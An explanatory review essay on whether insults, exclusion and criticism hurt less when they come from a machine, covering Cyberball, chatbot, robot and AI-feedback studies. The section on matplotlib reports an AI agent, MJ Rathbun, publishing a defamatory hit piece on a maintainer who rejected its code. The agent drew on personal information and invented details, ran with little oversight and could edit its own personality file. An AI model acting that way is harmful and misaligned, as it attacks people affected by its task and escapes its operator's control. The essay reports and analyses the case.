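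Finally, the effect of exclusion may be so large that it hides a real difference between humans and machines. If excluded participants already choose the lowest answers on the scale, they can't choose lower ones for humans, even if exclusion by humans feels worse. A separate problem is low statistical power. Hartgerink and colleagues calculate that a study would need 2,186 participants to detect interactions of the average size they found on both the first and last measures. The experiments in their analysis that could test for an interaction had 110 participants on average, which gave them an 8% chance of detecting one on the last measure. Jauch and colleagues' much larger sample makes low power a less convincing explanation for finding no difference, but a larger sample doesn't help if the scale has no room for one.

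### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with the usual four groups, in which human or computer players include or exclude the participant. It would then add three variations of the game with computer players, for which the explanations predict different results. In the first, three lights would replace the players, and a random draw would decide which comes on next. One of the lights would belong to the participant. In the second, each catch would cost the participant money. In the third, the researchers would make the computer players seem more humanlike before the game.

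| If the hurt comes from | A random draw replaces the players | Each catch costs money | The computer seems more human |
|---|---|---|---|
| An innate alarm | It hurts much less | It still hurts | No change |
| Anthropomorphism | It hurts much less | It still hurts | It hurts more |
| Frustration | It hurts about as much | Being left out is a relief | No change |

Each version would need its own inclusion group, since people might also enjoy a game less if it had no players or cost them money. An alarm could conceivably be so sensitive that it goes off when a light fails to come on. In that case, only the second column would distinguish it from frustration.

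Researchers could exclude people less severely to test whether the scale is missing a difference between being ignored by humans and being ignored by computers. If participants got half of their fair share of throws instead of almost none, their answers would be further from the bottom of the scale, and a difference could show up in them. The Ameca interviews suggest that half a share is about where people start to feel left out.

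If exclusion by humans has an effect of 1.4 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 1,600 people for the four basic groups alone to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% smaller effect for machines. This is feasible online, where Hartgerink and colleagues suggest running such studies. It would be harder with robots, since Erel and colleagues had to test participants one at a time, using a magnet under the table.

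## Whether insults and criticism from a machine hurt as much

An insult expresses an opinion of its target, unlike a player's decision to stop throwing the ball, so people have more reason to care whether a person or a program produced it. If being told that the source is a machine protects people from any kind of social aggression, it should protect them from insults.

The most direct test is Ludlage's experiment in Leiden, where rudeness raised negative emotion about 36% less when the speaker was labelled a chatbot than when it was labelled a human. The rudeness was mostly contrariness. The language model's instructions suggested telling people who love cooking that it wastes time, and people who like pop music that it is "trash".

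All six negative emotions rose under both labels, and all six rose less when people knew they were talking to a chatbot.

| Emotion | Added by rudeness, human label | Added by rudeness, chatbot label | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2.07 | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| Nervous | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Guilty | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Irritable | 2.07 | 1.30 | 0.37 |
| Upset | 1.86 | 1.34 | 0.28 |
| Distressed | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

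This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who feels angry usually feels irritable and upset too. Only one of the six interactions, the one for anger, was significant.

### Why the abstract reports no effect

The claim in the thesis's abstract that believing the partner was a human or a bot "did not affect participants' emotions" is based on the average difference between the two labels across polite and rude chats. Negative emotion differed between the labels by only 0.04 points after polite chats and by 0.55 after rude ones. The average, 0.29, was not significant (p = 0.074). Polite chats upset hardly anybody under either label, so including them roughly halves the label's apparent effect. The abstract also leaves out anger, for which even the average difference was significant (p = 0.011).

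The study is too small to settle much either way. If rudeness hurts less from a machine by as much as Ludlage measured, an experiment would need about 320 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study had 104, and only 20 of them met a rude "human". The participants were mostly young and highly educated.

The rude human and the rude chatbot also differed in more than their labels. The "human" was a character called Tom, who was instructed to make the other person "genuinely upset", to double down if they reacted emotionally and to escalate if they stayed calm. The rude chatbot was also supposed to annoy people, and could tell them that only naive people held their views, but it had no instruction to escalate. Tom may have been nastier, in which case the reduction due to the label is smaller than 36%.

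The 36% figure could also be too low, because ten people suspected that their "human" partner was fake. If they reacted as they would have to a chatbot, the reduction in hurt among those who believed the label would be about 42%. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one in the opposite direction, so 36% is only a rough estimate.

### Laughing at a rude chatbot

Participants also described the conversation in their own words. Several of those who talked to the rude chatbot found it funny or "sassy", and some enjoyed arguing with it. Others felt annoyed or sad, or disliked having a chatbot judge them morally. People who talked to the rude "human" mostly described irritation and feeling attacked, and some said their adrenaline had risen. Ludlage had a language model summarise these answers and did not count them, so it is unclear how many people were amused.

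It makes sense that people find a rude chatbot funnier than a rude stranger. They expect chatbots to be almost too polite, so they are surprised when one calls football boring, and the surprise is easier to enjoy if nobody means the remark. If a stranger said the same thing, they would wonder what they had done to deserve it.

The amusement affects how to interpret the discount. A 36% discount could mean that everybody was about a third less upset, or that 36% of people laughed the rudeness off completely while the rest were as upset as they would have been by a person. In the second case, the label made no difference to most people. The scores give some support to a mixture like this. Irritability varied about twice as much among people who met the rude chatbot (a standard deviation of 1.56) as among those who met the rude human (0.75). However, the group who met the human averaged 4.15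 out of 5, which left little room for their answers to vary.

People felt prouder after a rude chat than after a polite one under the human label (2.85 against 2.33), but less proud under the chatbot label (2.16 against 2.80), and this interaction was significant (p = 0.020). Ludlage suggests that people who argued with a rude human felt that they had stood up for themselves. Standing up to a chatbot may be less satisfying. Like the result for anger, this could be chance. Overall, rudeness from a chatbot lowered positive emotions by 0.59 points, about twice as much as rudeness from a "human" did (0.28), although this difference was far from significant. So the chatbot label may have made rudeness less upsetting without protecting people's positive emotions.

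### A robot that disparages its opponent

Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, studied whether a machine's insults affect what people do as well as how they feel. At Carnegie Mellon University, 40 people played 35 rounds of a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot that sat across the table. Regardless of how well they played, Pepper praised half of them with comments like "I have to say you are a great player" and told the other half that they were terrible players or that their play had become confused.

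In each round, the player chose one of eight gates to attack. Every gate displayed a reward R, a penalty Y and the probability g that a guard stood behind it, so its expected value was:

U = R(1 − g) − gY

A perfectly rational player would always choose the gate with the highest U. Real players don't, so the researchers assumed that the probability of choosing a gate is proportional to e^(λU) and estimated λ from people's choices. A λ of 0 means choosing at random, and higher values mean more rational play.

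The estimate was 0.51 for the disparaged players and 0.58 for the encouraged ones. When one gate was worth a point more than another, disparaged players were therefore 1.66 times as likely to choose the better gate as the worse one, and encouraged players were 1.79 times as likely. Roth and colleagues conclude that discouraging comments made people play less rationally, but they report no significance test for this difference. The two groups also won about as often, with 16 of the 20 disparaged players and 15 of the 20 encouraged ones beating the robot.

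Some participants then played a second session in which Pepper took the opposite tone. Those it had disparaged in the first session played more rationally than the others in both sessions (0.39 against 0.23, then 0.49 against 0.30). In this smaller group, the differences between players were apparently larger than the effect of the robot's comments, and the same might be true of the main result.

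The evidence about feelings is better. People whom the robot Pepper disparaged were less happy afterwards (p = 0.037) and liked the game less (p = 0.008) than people it encouraged. But there was no neutral group, so the encouragement may have cheered people up while the insults had little effect.

The experiment did not have a human speak the same lines, so it cannot show whether knowing that Pepper was a robot protected anyone. Donders Wonders' *Being discouraged by a robot hurts*, a blog post about the experiment, states that participants reacted to the insults as they would have if a real person had uttered them, but a person might have upset them much more. *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (2014) also lacks a human comparison. Users wrote more anger-related words to a chatbot with a negative tone than to one with a positive tone, but they did not retaliate, and their wording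 became more passive.

Two remarks from the interviews about Pepper are more informative than the scores. One participant disliked some of what it said, but added, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it". Another, whom Pepper had disparaged, said, "It kept making me doubt myself". Deciding that the robot is not to blame should reduce a player's anger, but it does not address their suspicion that they are playing badly.

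### Harsh verdicts on a test

People are more likely to doubt themselves when they are criticized for something they have just failed at. *When humans and computers induce social stress through negative feedback* (Thuillard, Adams and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that put 89 students in Switzerland in this situation. The students first attempted 15 word puzzles, including ten that fewer than 10% of people can solve. After five minutes, the experimenter handed two of the three groups a folder containing negative feedback on their performance. One group believed the experimenter's supervisor had written it by hand, and the other believed new deep-learning software had produced it. The third group received no feedback.

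Both versions had the same wording, including "Extremely low score" and a remark that the student seemed to have had great difficulty with a rather simple task. A pilot group had rated the wording 6.2 out of 7 for insensitivity. A person delivered the criticism on paper to both groups, so its supposed source differed but its delivery did not. Thuillard and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had changed both at once.

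Students criticized by either the supervisor (p < 0.001) or the software (p = 0.002) were angrier than those who weren't criticized, and anger did not differ between the two sources. Criticized students were also in a worse mood. The abstract says that both kinds of criticism made people feel stressed, but the software's effect on stress narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), while the supervisor's was clear. Stress did not differ significantly between the two sources (p = 0.24), but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more.

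Other reactions did depend on the source. The students felt that the software had treated them with less dignity, politeness and respect than the supervisor had (p = 0.007), although both used the same words. But the supervisor's criticism distracted them more from the tasks that followed (p = 0.04). The questions about distraction covered, among other things, whether they kept thinking about the feedback, felt threatened by it or questioned their abilities because of it.

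Neither source of criticism made the students do worse on later tests of attention and creativity. Students the software had criticised thought of more uses for a brick than those who got no feedback (6.0 against 4.2), though this was the only such difference among several tests. Perhaps people can set criticism aside when they have something else to concentrate on.

The team's earlier finding about unfair software did not replicate with a different task. In *Human and machine-induced social stress in complex work environments* (Thuillard, Audergon and colleagues, 2024), 90 students trained for over two hours to run a simulated space station's life-support system. A week later, some of them were told that they had scored 60 points out of 300 and could not use the group chat because they would probably disturb the others. Either the experimenter told them this in person or the program displayed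 it on the screen.

At the end, the criticised students' stress, anger and self-esteem were no different from those of a control group that received no criticism, so there was no harm for a label to reduce. Only the students criticised by the experimenter rated the experimenter as less fair than the control group did. However, ratings of the experimenter did not differ significantly between the students criticised by the experimenter and those criticised by the program (p = 0.11), so this is not clear evidence that the earlier result reversed. The comparison was also less well controlled than the earlier one, because one group heard the criticism face to face and the other read it.

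This experiment might have found so little for several reasons. Students answered the questions only after a long and demanding simulation, and may have recovered by then. The control group could not use the chat either, supposedly because of a fault. The researchers also presented some of the questions as an ethics committee's check on the experiment, so students might have answered kindly to keep the experimenter out of trouble.

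### Rejection by an interviewer

*Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007) used the full two-by-two design with a milder kind of bad news, rejection after a practice job interview. Forty psychology students answered ten recorded questions. They all heard the same voice, distorted so that it could plausibly belong to a person on a poor connection or to a computer. At the end, the interviewer accepted or rejected them.

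Students smiled more during the interview, and made more effort to fill silences, when they thought the interviewer was human. After a pause, they added something to their answers for 47% of the human's questions and 28% of the computer's. Aharoni and Fridlund interpret this as an attempt to impress or appease someone whose opinion matters, which fits other evidence that people fear a machine's judgement less. But the students behaved this way before they were rejected, so their behaviour does not show how much the rejection hurt.

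The label made no significant difference to how students felt after hearing the result. Aharoni and Fridlund write in their conclusion that participants were "more affected by a rejection from the human", but they found no such interaction in their tests of emotion. With groups of only ten, the figures for excitement can easily mislead. In the final ratings, rejected students were 2.90 points less excited than accepted ones with the human and 0.97 points less excited with the computer, a difference 67% smaller. But the students whom the human rejected were already less excited before they heard the result. When we compare how much each group's ratings changed, the difference is only about 21% smaller with the computer.

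The lower anger toward the machine is meaningless, because hardly anybody got angry about being rejected for a job that didn't exist. All four groups averaged below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most students who were told the interviewer was human also doubted it. Their belief averaged 0.35 on a scale from 0 (disbelief) to 1 (belief), compared with 0.90 for those who were told it was a computer.

### Imagined criticism at work

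In many studies of criticism by AI, participants imagine receiving it. This makes larger samples affordable, but it measures what people expect to feel, and they can be wrong about that.

In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review from a supervisor. The review praised them for meeting deadlines and told them to pay more attention to discussions and communication. Everyone read the same review, but some were told that the supervisor had written it, some that AI had polished the supervisor's draft, and some that AI had generated it and the supervisor had sent it unmodified. Participants expected the AI-generated review to make them feel worse, reduce their motivation and harm their relationship with the supervisor more than the one written by the supervisor alone. The AI-polished review did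 about as well as the purely human one. General anxiety about AI made little difference.

The participants had a human to resent as well as a machine, so this result doesn't clearly show that criticism from a machine hurts more. A supervisor who forwards an AI's text unchanged has not bothered to write two sentences about the employee. Marót and colleagues quote a Reddit user: "I want to know what my manager thinks of my performance, not AI". On this reading, people who learn that an AI wrote their review feel slighted by their supervisor. The review was also partly praise, which people value less from a machine, so the difference may have little to do with the criticism.

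Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement*, gave people purely negative feedback. In the first of their four experiments, 128 people imagined working in a call centre and received the same criticism from either a manager or an AI. Those criticised by the AI were more motivated to improve. The second experiment found this only for objective tasks, such as forecasting sales. For subjective tasks, such as handling relationships with people, criticism from a human was more motivating. The final experiment based the feedback on participants' actual performance and had the same results.

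Marót and colleagues may have found AI feedback less motivating because the feedback criticised how people communicate, which is subjective. People can reasonably trust software to count their calls but not to judge whether they were pleasant in a meeting.

However, people can be motivated by criticism and still be hurt by it. Wang and colleagues found that criticism from an AI motivated people more because they were more inclined to attribute it to themselves. People can put a manager's criticism down to prejudice, but this is harder with a machine that seems to have no motive. On this account, knowing that the critic is a machine takes away one defence against criticism. That is useful for an employer who wants people to improve, but people who cannot dismiss criticism may also lose confidence in their abilities.

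### Shame and anger

Knowing that the speaker is a machine could change which emotion people feel as well as how strongly they feel it. Shame usually involves accepting that you have fallen short and caring how you look to somebody else. Anger involves thinking that you were treated unfairly. A machine's criticism might therefore cause less shame, because nobody is looking down on you, and more anger, because you think a program has no right to talk to you that way.

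There is some indirect evidence that insults and criticism from a machine cause less shame. The students in the 2022 feedback experiment were less preoccupied and threatened by the software's criticism than by the supervisor's. In the Leiden experiment, guilt, the closest emotion to shame on the questionnaire, rose less when the rude speaker was labelled a chatbot. However, guilt did not rise much under either label, and the difference was not significant. None of these live experiments measured shame directly.

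There is less evidence that machines make people angrier than humans do. In the 2022 experiment, people considered software less fair but were no angrier with it, and in the Leiden study the chatbot label reduced anger. However, Thuillard and colleagues note that people in Zadro and colleagues' ball game tended to be angrier when a computer excluded them than when humans did.

The type of offence could explain part of this. A computer player that never throws you the ball is, like iCub, a product that doesn't work. A chatbot that argues about cooking is merely tiresome, while a stranger who does the same seems to be picking a fight. If so, labelling the speaker as a machine should reduce anger at its contempt, but leave anger at bad service unchanged or increase it.

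Credibility probably matters too. Tom's view that the gym is pointless tells you nothing about yourself, so without his contempt there is little to be upset about. But a test score might be right whoever reports it. This fits the live results reasonably well, since the chatbot label seemed to reduce the effect of plain rudeness but made no detectable difference to how angry people were about a harsh verdict on a test. However, the experiments are small and differ in many other ways, so the contrast could easily be an accident.

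An average would also be misleading if the label shifted people from one emotion to another. Suppose an insult from a person adds 3 points of shame and 1 of anger, while the same insult from a machine adds 1 of shame and 3 of anger. Negative emotion rises by 2 points on average in both cases, so D for the average is zero, as if the label had no effect, even though D is 0.67 for shame and −2 for anger. The two insults would probably have different consequences, since ashamed people tend to withdraw and angry people tend to complain or retaliate.

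To test whether insults and criticism from a machine hurt as much, researchers could give people either a groundless insult or a believable criticism of their work, label it as coming from a human or a machine, and measure shame, anger, self-doubt and amusement separately. They would also need a neutral message under each label for comparison.

### How mild laboratory insults are

Ethics rules rightly limit all of the live experiments to comparing mild rudeness from a person with mild rudeness from a machine, each on a single occasion. Ludlage forbade the language model to use slurs, threats or hateful content, and told participants afterwards that any irritation had been intentional. In the 2022 feedback experiment, the pilot group judged the verdict insensitive but free of threats. In the 2024 feedback experiment, the experimenter apologised for the deception and made sure that participants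 accepted it before they left.

An ethics committee would probably not let researchers send students, in the name of a real person, a message like the one Vidhay Reddy got from Gemini. It is unclear whether the discount for such a message would be larger or smaller than the one in Leiden. It could be smaller if a severe message frightens people so much that they don't stop to think about the source. In the ultimatum game, the discount was smaller for the most insulting offer, though the numbers were tiny. The discount could also be larger for threats, because a person who wants you dead could come and find you, which a homework chatbot can't do. Knowing that a threat came from a chatbot therefore rules out a real danger as well as an unpleasant opinion.

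## Attacks that a machine makes in public

When a machine attacks someone in public, the target can lose standing with people who read the attack, even if the words themselves hurt very little. The size of the audience therefore affects how much a machine label can help.

Suppose a public attack by a person causes 4 points of distress through its contempt and another 4 because the target worries about what readers will think. If knowing that the attacker is a machine halves the distress from contempt but doesn't change the worry, the total falls from 8 points to 6, and D is 0.25. If a bigger audience raises the worry to 12 points, the total falls only from 16 to 14, and D is about 0.13. Knowing that the attacker is a machine should therefore remove a smaller share of the distress as an attack spreads, unless readers also take the attack less seriously because it came from a machine.

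### A rejected change to matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had received a surge of poor code from AI tools, so the maintainers required every proposed change to involve a human who understood it. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make matplotlib slightly faster, and Shambaugh rejected it.

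The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to act online with little oversight. It had chosen a task that the maintainers had set aside for beginners. In a second post, Shambaugh explained that he had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have spent fixing it himself, because he wanted new programmers to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having.

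The agent responded with a link to an article on its own blog and the words "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to the roughly 1,100-word article, Shambaugh had rejected the code because he felt threatened by AI, was insecure and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". It used his own work on speeding up matplotlib as evidence of hypocrisy. It also contained personal information from elsewhere on the internet and some invented details. The agent later published an apology, then kept proposing changes to other projects.

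Shambaugh wrote that he could "handle a blog post" and that watching AI agents get angry was "funny, almost endearing". He also wrote that "the appropriate emotional response is terror", but this was mainly about what these agents might do next, such as blackmailing people. A month later, he told Weiss (2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*) that the article "didn't bother me personally" and that he was "never fearful at all" because he knew there was no unhinged person behind it.

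This suggests that the label protected Shambaugh from fear. But he also told Weiss that people in his position need a thick skin, so he might have shrugged off most of the article even if a human had written it. He may also have become more certain in hindsight. He wrote in his third post that he had already identified the author as an AI agent when the article appeared, but he told Weiss that he "wasn't sure if it was or not at first".

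What did bother him was the thought of somebody else reading the article and forming the wrong opinion of him.

### How readers divided

Shambaugh estimated, without counting, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. Commenters generally took its side when somebody had linked directly to its blog, and not when they had read his account or the full discussion of the code. People who comment may not be typical readers.

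Most of these readers probably knew the author was supposed to be an AI agent, because the article's main complaint was that Shambaugh had rejected its code for that reason. He told Weiss that some of the damaging claims were technically true but would be bad only if their author were a person. Turning away a program isn't discrimination in the way that turning someone away for belonging to a class of people is. Readers who think an AI agent can suffer prejudice don't accept this distinction, and in the comments under his posts, a few compared his decision to racism. For them, the machine label may have made the attack more persuasive.

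People can also join in an attack that a machine started. The first comment under Shambaugh's account told him that "this clanker", a slang word for a robot, was worth more than he was. If a person wrote that comment, knowing that a machine wrote the original article is no reason to discount the comment.

Shambaugh also worried that if a future employer asked ChatGPT to review his application, it might find the article and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite. He gives no evidence that this has happened, but the news site Ars Technica soon covered the story with AI-generated quotations that he had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that one of the journalists, who was ill and rushing, had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrases as quotations. The site retracted the story and apologised. The invented quotations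 weren't hostile to Shambaugh, so they don't show that a chatbot would take the agent's side.

It is hard to say how much the attack damaged him. He mentions no lost job or broken friendship, and he spent hours that day writing his own account, which he believes has worked "for now". He calls the article defamatory in his posts, but he told Weiss he didn't consider it libellous. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* questions in its title whether "cyberbullied" is the right word. Researchers usually define cyberbullying as deliberate and repeated harm, and it is doubtful whether the agent's few posts were either, though they did attack his reputation.

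### What the evidence shows about who was responsible

Public records on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's maintainers review code, show the proposal, its rejection and the link to the article. They also show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the article appeared eight hours in. No person works like that, so a program was almost certainly running the account. The records can't show whether anybody told the program to attack Shambaugh, because a private instruction would not appear in them.

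The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called it a "social experiment". In the statement that Shambaugh published in his fourth post, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments on its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it only that it "should act more professional". They didn't explain why they left the agent running for six more days.

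The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, to push back when humans or AI tried to bully it, and not to be an "asshole". The file doesn't mention attacking anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator didn't know when the instruction not to stand down first appeared.

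All of this comes from an unidentified person with a motive to play down their part. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. He favours autonomy partly because the agent produced long posts quickly and its polished style differed from the operator's misspelt one. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media had concluded that nobody could know whether the agent was autonomous or even real. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but noted that a person could easily make one do it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) records the attack as an allegation.

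Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether a person was behind the article, because attacks like this are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is a reasonable view of the danger to society, but a person's involvement affects whether the target should take comfort in knowing that a machine wrote the article. People have reason to discount a machine's insult if nobody holds them in contempt. By Shambaugh's own odds, there is a one-in-four chance that a person wanted the article published, or at least approved of it.

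### A bot that exposes pay gaps

No human published the same article about Shambaugh, so his case can't show whether readers discount a machine's accusations. An experiment on a more respectable kind of public attack provides a comparison. In 2021, two people in Britain created a Twitter account that automatically replied to companies' International Women's Day posts with each company's official gender pay gap. Two years later, the account had more than 247,000 followers.

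In March 2023, researchers showed 600 people in the United Kingdom a simulated Twitter feed. Two of the three groups saw a post in which Procter & Gamble promoted its support for equality, along with a comment that the company paid women 21% less than men. The comment appeared under the name of the pay gap bot for one group and under that of a user called Taylor Jacobsen for the other. The third group saw only unrelated posts. Everyone then rated the company on scales from 1 to 7.

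| Average rating of the company | Unrelated posts | Comment from the bot | Comment from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypocrisy | 4.09 | 4.51 | 4.60 |
| Anger toward it | 1.77 | 2.88 | 2.76 |
| Credibility | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.23 |
| Intention to boycott it | 3.41 | 3.58 | 3.50 |

Both comments made people angrier at the company and damaged its credibility, but neither significantly increased their intention to boycott it. No rating differed significantly between the bot's comment and the user's. Measured by readers' anger, D is −0.12. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.2, so readers are unlikely to have discounted the bot's comment by much.

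The main reason may be that readers didn't notice the label. Only 27% of the people who saw the bot's comment recognised afterwards that it had come from a bot. Those who remembered both the comment and its source reacted in much the same way, but there were at most about 55 of them in the bot group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people react when they know a machine made the accusation. It gives better support for the conclusion that labelling a social media post does little to protect a target's reputation in practice, because most readers overlook the label.

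The accusation was also unusually easy to believe from a machine, because the real bot takes its figures from a government website and a program can copy a number as reliably as a person can. A bot has no such source for claims about somebody's motives, such as that a programmer is insecure, so readers might be more sceptical of them. The target was also a large company, and readers may be more willing to think badly of a large company than of a volunteer.

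### AI-written abuse without a label

People often don't know that they are reading a machine's words. In *AI can be cyberbullying perpetrators*, Pei, Wang and Chua (2025) compared abuse written by people with abuse written by a language model, without at first telling participants which was which. This comparison tests whether a machine can write something as hurtful as a person can, but it can't show whether people are less hurt when they know that a machine wrote it.

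The researchers took sexist, racist and otherwise abusive messages from collections of real posts and had Meta's Llama 2 model write similar ones. Each of the 363 American participants rated one human message and one AI message of the same type, imagining they had seen them on social media. For sexism and racism, ratings of discomfort, harm and severity did not differ significantly between the human and AI messages. In the abuse group, participants rated the AI messages worse on all three measures. The AI message made 76% uncomfortable, compared with 61% for the human message, and 79% considered the AI message severe, compared with 57% for the human message.

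This may be due to the samples rather than to any special ability of machines to be cruel. The collection of human abuse combined abusive posts with merely offensive or aggressive ones, so some may have been fairly mild, while the model may have produced more direct insults.

When then asked who had written each message, 77% of participants attributed the AI message to a human, the same share as for the human message. Only 9% recognised the AI message as AI-written, and participants were no better than chance at telling the two apart. Many explained that the messages were too emotional or opinionated for a machine. So even if knowing that a machine wrote an attack protects people, few will be protected when they have only the text to go on.

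At the end, participants learned that the model had written one of the messages and rated their discomfort with it again.

| Type of message | Uncomfortable before they were told | Uncomfortable after |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 75% | 64% |
| Racist | 60% | 59% |
| Otherwise abusive | 76% | 70% |

The ratings improved significantly only for sexist messages. Even that improvement may not be due to the label. An insult might bother people less the second time they read it, and nobody rated a message twice without learning who had written it. The participants were also mostly white men, so many of them were judging sexism and racism aimed at other people. Over 90% of each group agreed that protecting people from cyberbullying by AI is as important as protecting them from cyberbullying by humans. Many cited the psychological harm, and some cited how quickly AI can spread abuse.

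### What makes public abuse harmful

Online harassment typically involves more than a single hostile message. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Platforms Are Fighting Online Abuse* (2023), Rumman Chowdhury and a co-author argue that blocking and muting do little against groups that send continuous abuse from different accounts. Even a target who blocks them has already seen the "deluge".

A machine label could make receiving so many hostile messages less upsetting in one respect. Someone who receives a thousand of them will naturally conclude that many people despise them. If they learn that one program sent every message, they know that the number of people who despise them is probably closer to one, or zero. But the messages still make it harder to find the ones they want to read, and take time to deal with.

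Machines also make large volumes of abuse more likely. The Berkman Klein Center's *Generative AI as a Vector for Harassment and Harm* quotes the cyberbullying researcher Sameer Hinduja, who points out that harassers once needed time, creativity and effort for each attack and can now automate the work. The Cyberbullying Research Center warns that AI can assemble a dossier on somebody in minutes, rather than the days or weeks a person might need, and use it to personalise threats. So even if each message hurt half as much coming from a machine, a target who received ten times as many could easily end up worse off.

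Knowing that the attacker is a machine protects people even less against persistent attacks. Human harassers get tired, bored or embarrassed, so a target can hope they will stop. A program may continue for as long as somebody pays for the computer, and knowing this could make the target feel more helpless. An article on a public website also stays there whether or not a machine wrote it.

The label could help most by easing a target's fear that the attack will escalate offline. Shambaugh was relieved of this fear because he did not believe that an obsessive person had written the article. However, a program can publish somebody's address for people to use, so even a target who is sure that no human ordered the attack may have reason to be afraid.

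The attacker's identity also matters. In a 2020 survey of 2,492 research and teaching staff at five Finnish universities, 30% reported work-related online harassment in the previous six months. Those whose harasser was a colleague had more severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that abuse is worse from somebody the target has to keep working with. A machine label would help a great deal if it ruled out colleagues, but it can't, because it doesn't tell the target who is running the machine.

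Labelling automated accounts could protect people more by helping software filter the messages than by making them hurt less. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* criticises platforms for making people encounter abuse, often repeatedly, before any action is taken. It examines a system that would detect likely abuse and quarantine it, leaving the user to decide whether to look. If automated accounts were reliably labelled, users could quarantine all unsolicited messages from them without having to see them first.

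### The person behind the machine

Being told, correctly, that a machine wrote a message can mislead the target about whether anyone wishes them harm. An agent may attack someone without its operator wanting it to, as MJ Rathbun's operator says happened. But a hostile person can also choose a target and have a program write the attack. The program has no contempt for the target in either case, but the hostile person does, and the target then has as much reason to be hurt and frightened as if that person had typed every word.

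Under Shambaugh's fourth post, a reader described deleting a social media page after a stalker programmed 300 bots to send insults containing the reader's personal information. Nobody has verified the story, but it illustrates how little protection there can be in knowing that insults come from bots when the target also knows that someone went to the trouble of building 300 of them.

Experiments on whether people react to a computer or to its programmer don't settle how they react to an operator like this. Sundar and Nass found that people respond to the computer itself, but their participants had no reason to think the programmer had singled them out. A target who suspects that a stalker is behind the machine will probably think about the stalker rather than the machine.

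Most targets can't find out whether a hostile person is behind the machine. Shambaugh told Weiss that tracing MJ Rathbun's operator would have required a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to Google, and might still have failed. He was also unusually well prepared, because he had used AI agents himself and could read the activity log. Someone without this background might imagine a stalker behind a malfunctioning program, or dismiss a real stalker's threats as a malfunction.

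People can also pretend to be machines. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It is unclear how often these people typed the posts themselves and how often they prompted their agents. Either way, a harasser could use the machine label as a disguise, and a target who believed it would be less careful around a person who intended harm.

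## Children, lonely people and others at greater risk

Most participants in the experiments on source labels were students or other adult volunteers. Children, lonely people and people with mental illness might fare worse, either because hostility from anyone hurts them more or because knowing that the speaker is a machine helps them less. Only the second reason would lower D for them.

A machine can hurt one group more than others even if the label protects that group more. Suppose an insult from a person adds 4 points of distress for most adults and 8 for lonely ones, while the same insult from a chatbot adds 2 and 3. The chatbot hurts lonely people more, but the label removes about 63% of their distress (D ≈ 0.63) and only half of other adults' (D = 0.5). This could happen if lonely people especially fear what other people think of them.

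Comparing D between groups takes a very large experiment, because D is hard to estimate even for one group. Suppose exclusion by people has an effect of 1.4 standard deviations at every age, and that learning a computer was responsible halves the effect for adults but doesn't change it for children. Researchers would need about 1,000 participants, half of them children, for an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference. Researchers have mostly studied simpler questions, such as how exclusion by people affects children or how people who want company see chatbots.

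### How exclusion affects children

In *On-line ostracism affects children differently from adolescents and adults* (Abrams, Weick and colleagues, 2011), 41 children aged 8 or 9, 79 teenagers aged 13 or 14 and 46 students aged about 20 played three short rounds of Cyberball. In one round, the other players excluded them. After each round, participants answered one question about each of the four needs and one about how much they had enjoyed playing.

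Exclusion threatened all four needs at every age. It damaged the youngest children's self-esteem more than the teenagers', but not significantly more than the adults'. It threatened their sense of belonging less than that of either older group, and enjoyment fell by similar amounts at all three ages. There is therefore little sign that exclusion hurts children more overall, but with 41 young children and one question per need, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

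All the participants thought they were playing with real people, so the experiment can't show whether a machine label would have helped. Whether the other players were real came up as a question in pilot work, and the researchers replaced the game's usual figures with names to make children less likely to doubt it. Some children that age evidently do wonder whether they are playing with a person, but it is less clear how much better they would feel if they knew they weren't.

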